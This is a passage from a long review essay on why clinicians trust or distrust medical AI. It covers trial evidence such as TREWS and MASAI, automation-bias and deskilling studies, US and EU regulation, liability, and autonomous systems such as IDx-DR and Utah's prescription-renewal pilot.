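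Unclear benefits may also help explain why growth in use has stalled. Fierce Healthcare reports that fewer clinicians expected AI to save them time in the 2026 survey than a year earlier. Lack of training seems less important for chatbots, since doctors are the heavier users even though only 18% of them rate their institution's training highly. Lack of training could matter much more for a hospital system whose alerts are easy to misread.

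None of these studies measured how much adoption would increase if clinicians trusted AI more and nothing else changed. To find out, researchers could introduce the same accurate tool at many hospitals and randomly assign some to a programme that demonstrates its accuracy to staff, and others to better integration with patient records. The existing evidence suggests that distrust contributes to slow adoption, but its effect is often hard to separate from the effects of practical obstacles and poor results. Distrust probably isn't the main cause of slow adoption for tools that only advise.

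### Whether the distrust is reasonable

Clinicians have good reason to doubt that a typical AI device helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 FDA-listed devices to registered prospective trials, and they classified four of those 34 studies as retrospective after examining the designs. Three of the 34 evaluated outcomes for patients, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute, and three measured effects on hospital processes.

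Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three linked trials, while anaesthesiology, with 22 devices, had none. Only three of the 34 trials tested AI that guides treatment, so evidence is scarcest for the kind of system needed before treatment could become automatic. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had fewer than 500 participants.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they probably missed some trials that began after authorisation or that the summaries don't mention. But even if ten times as many devices had been through a trial with patient outcomes, the share would be only about 2%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count, covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023. It found details of a study for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomised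 trials.

A lack of trials doesn't show that a device is useless. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the lack may be common to medical devices in general. They blame much of it on incentives. Start-ups attract investors by getting clearance, insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves outcomes, and a long trial may end after the company has replaced the version it tested. If they are right, a campaign to build trust would not address the cause of the doubt.

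When researchers do run trials, the results are mixed. Marwaha and Kvedar discuss a review of 65 randomised trials of AI-based tools. Nearly 40% of the trials found no clinical benefit over standard care, though most of the tools had looked accurate during development, with a median area under the curve of 0.81. A doctor who hears only that a new model is accurate therefore has good reason to wait for more evidence.

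Ratnaparkhi and colleagues argue that doctors who worry about AI errors may be comparing AI with perfection, when they should compare it with human clinicians, who also make mistakes. That is the right comparison, but doctors can make it only if someone has tested care with the tool against care without it. For most devices on the FDA list, there is no public evidence of such a test.

Distrust is harder to defend when strong evidence supports a tool. A doctor who rejects every AI product because most are untested would also reject the few that help patients.

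### TREWS and the problem of prompt responses

TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, shows that clinicians can be quite willing to work with a machine-learning model, but that it is hard to prove that doing so helps. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

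Clinicians were supposed to dismiss alerts for patients who did not have sepsis, so confirming only 38% does not mean they distrusted the rest. The 89% response rate is better evidence that they were willing to use the tool, since staff who had given up on it would have stopped answering.

In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis who all had a TREWS alert, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when the alert was confirmed within three hours than when it was confirmed later or not at all. The study did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points for the difference, after adjustment for differences between patients.

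Clinicians may respond faster to patients who would have done better anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert that has no effect on anyone's survival. Half have obvious sepsis, and their doctors have already started tests. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for this group, and 10% of the group die. The other half are harder to diagnose. Clinicians promptly confirm 40% of the alerts for that group, and 20% of the group die.

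| | Prompt confirmation | Late or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 40 of 400 died | 10 of 100 died |
| Confusing illness | 40 of 200 died | 60 of 300 died |
| All | 80 of 600 died (13.3%) | 70 of 400 died (17.5%) |

Mortality appears 4.2 percentage points lower when the alert is confirmed promptly, even though the alert had no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove this difference only if the records show which patients had obvious sepsis.

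Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, using old records from two health systems. They replaced TREWS with simulated coin flips that fired an alert at a random time after each patient reached the emergency department. They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 into a "prompt" group, and everyone else into a "late" group.

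The random alerts could not have helped anyone, because the patients' treatment was already over. Even so, mortality was 3.3% in the prompt group and 6.4% in the late group at one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% at the other. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity did not remove the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result, a sign that doctors had already started to investigate sepsis. The TREWS study had not made that adjustment.

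The critique shows that a difference as large as the one in the TREWS study can appear without any benefit from an alert, but it does not prove that TREWS was useless. Nemati and colleagues deliberately used lactate results to form their groups, and real clinicians' response times may depend less on those results. The critique had also not been peer reviewed. Two of its researchers had co-founded a company, Healcisio, and the San Diego group had developed COMPOSER, a rival sepsis model.

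A change that helped TREWS gain acceptance may have made its benefit harder to detect. After feedback from clinicians, the developers programmed it to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. That probably reduced false alarms, but it also meant that more of its alerts arrived when doctors already had reason to suspect sepsis.

Randomisation avoids bias from differences in who responds promptly to an alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment, though faster antibiotics do not guarantee that more patients survive.

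*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death when hospitals used sepsis alerts (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). But hospitals often improve other parts of sepsis care when they introduce an alert, and before-and-after studies can't separate the effects.

### Mammography, where the evidence is stronger

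Breast screening is the best example of what happens when medical AI has strong evidence. MASAI, a Swedish trial that began in 2021, randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, software scored the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. Every decision involved a radiologist, unlike under the strategy in the Utrecht study.

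The trial's first results, published in 2023, covered about 80,000 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and were often missed by the earlier one. The full results, published in 2026, covered roughly 106,000 women and showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse by this measure.

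MASAI also shows a gap in the count of FDA devices. Its software, Transpara, has FDA clearance, but Abulibdeh and colleagues list no trial conducted solely in one country outside the United States. Their count of 34 therefore cannot include MASAI, although they cite it elsewhere in the article.

Adoption of AI in breast screening has not closely followed the evidence. Denmark's Capital Region started using AI to help read mammograms in November 2021, well before the Swedish MASAI trial had published any results. England was more cautious. In 2025, when MASAI's early results were already available, the government announced another trial, EDITH, with nearly 700,000 women. This could reflect distrust, but the people running a national programme also have to know whether a Swedish result applies to their own scanners, staff and patients.

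Mammography also has practical advantages that have little to do with trust. Where two radiologists already read every scan, AI can replace one of the readings without changing much else, and a shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a reason to pay for it. The cancer-care professionals whom Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed reported little disruption from AI in some kinds of screening, but expected more with three-dimensional breast imaging. They did not see the lack of explanations as a significant obstacle when AI reads images, although some worried that colleagues would review its results less critically.

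## Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Hospitals that use advisory AI depend on clinicians to catch its errors, so it matters how many they catch.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and the doctor who reviews them catches 60% of the errors. She stops 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, and the other 20, or 2% of the total, reach patients. She may also override some of the 950 correct ones. If she replaces 4% of those with something worse, she adds 38 errors. The total is then 58, more than if nobody had reviewed the recommendations. In general:

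share of patients who get a wrong decision = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × v

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and v is the share of correct recommendations she overrides. The formula assumes that she corrects every error she catches. Review reduces the number of errors only if v is below e × c / (1 − e), which is 3.2% in this example. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.6%, so a more accurate system leaves a reviewer less room for her own mistakes. But errors differ in seriousness, so a hospital might accept many small ones to prevent a fatal one.

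### Why reviewers miss errors

Time pressure can greatly reduce the share of errors a doctor catches. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and she catches 80% of the errors when she checks a recommendation against the patient's data but 20% when she only glances at it. To catch 60% overall, she has to check two-thirds of the recommendations properly. If she has time to check only a third, she catches 40%, and 3% of all recommendations are errors that reach patients. Vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

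Rare errors are also easy to miss. A doctor who reviews 40 results a day encounters two errors a day if the error rate is 5%, but only one every five working weeks if it is 0.1%. After hundreds of correct results, she has good reason to check less carefully. Most experiments can't measure this effect because researchers plant errors in 30% to 50% of cases to get enough data.

Clinicians take longer to notice a plausible error, such as an invented finding in a summary, than an obvious one, such as a dose ten times too high. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify.

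### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive-care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous treatment advice. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians saw six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse.

The physician assessed each patient and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician could change the doses. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each physician saw six, of which four were safe and two involved extreme overdoses or underdoses.

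Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Including requests for a second opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, which leaves about six that nobody stopped or questioned.

If physicians reacted the same way to a real system whose recommendations were unsafe 5% of the time, then in every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. About seven of every eight interruptions would be unnecessary for safety. A physician who stops a safe dose hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since the dose she would choose may be just as good. But a system that staff interrupted this often would not save them much work.

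The conditions also made errors easier to catch, because the physicians had no time pressure, they had already chosen their own doses, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped. Physicians would probably catch a smaller share of errors on a busy ward or if the errors were subtler.

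Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to its explanations and did not go back to the patient's data. They probably recognised the doses as wrong because the doses were so far from their own. This comparison would be less likely to reveal a dose that was only moderately wrong.

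Colleagues affected the results too. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%, so a junior doctor alone at night would lose an important safeguard. When the "nurse" argued against the physician's decision, two junior physicians changed their minds and let an unsafe recommendation go ahead.

### Measuring reliance in both directions

A high catch rate is easy to achieve by rejecting everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. To measure it, researchers record a clinician's judgement before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

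| First judgement | AI advice | Clinician keeps the first judgement | Clinician switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If the clinician already agrees with the AI before seeing its advice, the result doesn't show whether the clinician relies on it, even if both are wrong. Many experiments also don't record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so they can show only whether people did better or worse with it.

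### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build their trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

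| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The effect may differ in size in practice, because real products are wrong less often and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

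Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI.

This study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors. In ordinary screening, AI may help readers find more cancers than it causes them to miss. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

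Language models can mislead doctors in similar ways. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

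All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The training did not prevent the harm, and without an untrained group, the trial could not show whether the training reduced it. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read the flawed advice may therefore have been larger than the average across all participants.

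### Ignoring correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by not using good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

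The physicians would probably have done better by copying the model's answers. Some may have under-relied on the model, dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked poor questions and so never received the good answer. The trial did not distinguish between these explanations. In a later trial, physicians' performance on patient-care tasks improved modestly with GPT-4, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

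Reliance is harder to detect in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so physicians did not seem to be copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about automation bias, but the notes would look the same if physicians had ignored useful advice.

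### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to find what the software misses, but they might lose that ability if they always work with its help. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas (growths that can become cancer). Some clinics use AI that draws a box around suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this kind of AI. They compared only colonoscopies performed without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suggested that over-reliance on AI partly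 explained it.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the decline. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

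A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors after they used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

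| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their measure also leaves out smaller growths, which doctors may be more likely to overlook. And the inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

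Even a temporary loss of skill would matter if the AI stopped working during a busy clinic. The loss would also make the doctor less able to catch the system's errors, since she would be less likely to notice a growth that the software had not marked.

### Designs that might improve reliance

One simple proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This makes any disagreement visible and gives them something to compare the advice with. The physicians in the sepsis simulation did this, which may partly explain why they stopped so many unsafe doses. But they all did it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

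Recording a judgement first is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such designs reduce over-reliance but take more effort. The extra effort is a serious drawback if the hospital bought the system to save time. Recording a judgement first also helps little with an alert about something the clinician had not thought to look for.

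A randomised trial gives some support for warning clinicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a test with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Researchers derived the ratings and traffic lights from three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

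This method may have looked better than it is because researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Those models may share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, just as the models that checked the bleed detector sometimes repeated its mistakes, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

The format of the advice also matters, though not always as designers expect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports an experiment in which 228 US critical-care physicians chose treatments for up to six difficult cases. The researchers expected less prescriptive advice to encourage independent thinking.

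| Advice shown | Optimal choices, by the experts' scores | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did far better than the recommendations themselves, partly because they often replaced a poor recommendation with a similar but better treatment. One physician spent more time on the patient, explaining, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

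However, none of the formats was significantly better than no advice. Physicians also moved towards the exact treatment recommended about as much when the recommendation was poor as when it was good, so some over-reliance remained.

Showing people more of how a system reached its advice can increase their reliance on it without helping them find errors. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and specifications. Some participants could also see the two assessments behind the advice. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, even though it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Doctors might behave differently, but a hospital should test this kind of display with deliberately wrong advice before treating it as a safeguard.

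### When review protects patients

Human review works best when reviewers have their own evidence and enough time to use it. Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, using reports on electrical studies of nerves and muscles. They randomly assigned 200 patients to a report written by a physician or one drafted by AI and revised by a physician. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the AI drafts scored 0.70 and the revised reports scored 0.94, the same as the reports physicians wrote alone.

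The review repaired the drafts, but the three physicians rated the reduction in their workload at only 1.7 out of 5. Sparrow and Hatherley had predicted this problem in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019), arguing that doctors would need to confirm an AI's decision through their own deliberation. A hospital that expects AI to save a lot of time may therefore be tacitly assuming that its staff will check less thoroughly.

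A hospital might use AI to double the number of scans each radiologist reads while still relying on her to catch its mistakes. If she no longer has time to examine each scan properly, her signature adds little protection, but it makes her the obvious person to blame when an error reaches a patient. The same is true of a nurse who must approve a risk score without access to the data behind it.

A hospital has to measure clinicians' review of the AI to find out whether it works. Sánchez proposes two safety indicators, which are how often clinicians override the AI and how well they perform without it. Someone also has to establish which recommendations were correct, because a clinician who overrides 10% of them may be rejecting the wrong ones.

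Measuring how often clinicians catch a system's errors takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Even with 50 known errors and a catch rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Finding 50 errors takes about 1,000 recommendations if the system is wrong 5% of the time and about 10,000 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time, and experts would have to check them all. A hospital could instead plant known errors in a test set, though staff may be more alert if they know it is a test.

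## Law, liability and the systems allowed to act

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe treat a clinician who can check the software as an important safeguard, so software that leaves the decision to a clinician often faces lighter rules than software that acts on its own. Experiments show, however, that clinicians miss many of the software's errors. Regulators have allowed a few systems to complete a clinical task alone, but they asked for much more evidence in some cases than in others.

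### The American exemption for advice

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software has to pass four tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
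3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and shows the guideline behind the warning can pass all four tests, in which case its maker can sell it without FDA review. Software that marks a clot on a scan fails the first test, even though a radiologist checks every mark. An insulin controller fails the first test because it analyses sensor readings, and the third because it changes the dose instead of recommending a change to a professional. A chatbot that advises patients directly also fails the third test.

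For the fourth test, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how its logic works and how they validated it. This is easy for a points score and much harder for a neural network. The test depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do, so passing it doesn't show that doctors review anything in practice. The FDA generally still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a nurse with a minute to answer an alert can hardly review its basis.

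On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these tests. The old guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Congress did not change the statute, so the FDA could later reverse this policy. The old rule may not have protected patients much. In the sepsis experiment with 228 critical-care physicians, those who saw a single recommendation did at least as well as those who saw several options.

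The new guidance makes it easier to sell software that advises, but not software that acts. The maker of a closed-loop controller still has to satisfy the FDA about sensor errors, delays and faults. A company with a dosing algorithm can avoid that work if the algorithm shows the dose to a doctor and passes the four tests. An algorithm that analyses a monitor's signal cannot avoid it, because it counts as a device whether it advises or acts.

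### Human oversight in Europe

European device law also sets stricter requirements for systems that control treatment than for those that only advise. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually starts in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and moves up if a wrong decision could do serious harm. The regulation places closed-loop treatment devices in class III, the highest.

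The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret or disregard their output, and stop them. Makers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

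The Act does not require anyone to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so an insulin pump that its wearer can switch off could comply. But an off switch protects the wearer only if someone notices a problem in time, and the wearer may not notice one while asleep.

The oversight duty does not apply yet. EU lawmakers originally set it to start in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the start dates for the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The duty therefore can't explain why so little European AI controls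 treatment now, though some companies may already be designing products with it in mind.

### Who is liable for a wrong decision

A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice generally must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this test to doctors who receive AI advice. The table covers the four situations in which the patient is harmed.

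| AI advice | Was it right? | What the doctor did | Probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Rejected it | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Followed it | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejected it | No |
| Unusual care | No | Followed it | Yes |

In all four cases, the doctor is safe from liability if she gave standard care, so she has a legal reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. This hardly affects AI that reads scans, because she can check what it marks. It is a serious obstacle for a learned policy for treating sepsis, which could improve care only by departing from usual practice. A doctor might refuse to follow such a policy even if she thought it was probably right.

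*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI system recommended a drug dose. The participants were about 2,000 US adults. When the AI recommended the standard dose, they judged the doctor more favourably if he followed the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not give him similar protection.

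A doctor who overrides an AI can look especially bad if the AI turns out to have been right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults descriptions of lawsuits over a missed diagnosis. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this might follow up AI findings that she believes are false alarms, which would protect her in court but mean more tests for patients.

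These experiments used short written cases, but real jurors hear lawyers, experts and a judge's instructions. There are few verdicts to compare the results with. Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello said in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not decided such questions and "have not been asked to yet".

If a closed-loop device gives a harmful dose, no clinician chose it, so the patient is more likely to bring a claim against the maker. In the United States, the claim's chances depend partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over the design of a device that passed the FDA's strictest review. Makers of devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route have much less protection. In Europe, a new product liability directive explicitly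 treats software as a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove.

Makers of advisory software can argue that the doctor made the decision, which gives them a commercial reason to sell advice. That reason would remain even if every doctor trusted the product.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

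Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency authorised.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care practices. Practice staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after about four hours of training. A specialist reading centre then judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images, without seeing the software's results.

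Among the 819 patients included in the main analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. If 100 of 1,000 screened patients had the disease, the software would find about 87 of them and miss 13, and would also refer about 84 patients without the disease. An unnecessary referral leads to an eye examination the patient did not need. A missed case is more serious, but a negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months, and the disease usually develops slowly.

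The software checks for only one eye disease, using images from a specified camera. It is for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. It does not check for glaucoma or choose a treatment. If the images are too poor to judge, the operator retakes them, and if that fails, the patient goes to an eye specialist. In the trial, the software gave a result for 96% of patients.

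The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should take responsibility for its failures. Holding the developer responsible is reasonable for a screening result, because a family doctor who never interprets the photograph cannot catch a mistake.

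There is also good evidence that the screening reaches more patients. In a randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), all of the young people offered AI screening at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

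Few American clinics used it in the early years, even though it was allowed to act alone, had been tested in a trial and had an insured developer. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,097 claims for AI screening for diabetic eye disease in a large US database up to June 2023. The database does not include every patient, but the number is still tiny given that about 38 million Americans have diabetes. Distrust may have contributed. A small practice also has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and screen enough patients to cover the cost.

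### Adjusting insulin between appointments

In 2026 the FDA cleared UpDoc, the language-model system that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. Clearance alone does not show that patients do better with it.

A small trial at Stanford suggests why adjusting insulin doses suits software. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues randomly assigned 32 adults to a voice assistant or usual care for eight weeks (*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, 2023). The assistant asked about glucose readings and told patients how to change their dose under a clinician's instructions. Patients with the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while more than half of those in usual care had not reached one after 56 days. The clinician had already decided how the dose should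 change with the readings, so the assistant did not have to work that out. Patients injected each dose themselves and could refuse it.

### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has gone further by letting AI take over part of a licensed professional's job. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented Doctronic as the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally.

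The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms under which software can renew prescriptions. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent tests. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and the patient or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

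The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin C and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Mello considers most of them low risk, but an inappropriate renewal of a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding. The state later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

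Doctors' checks become less frequent in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

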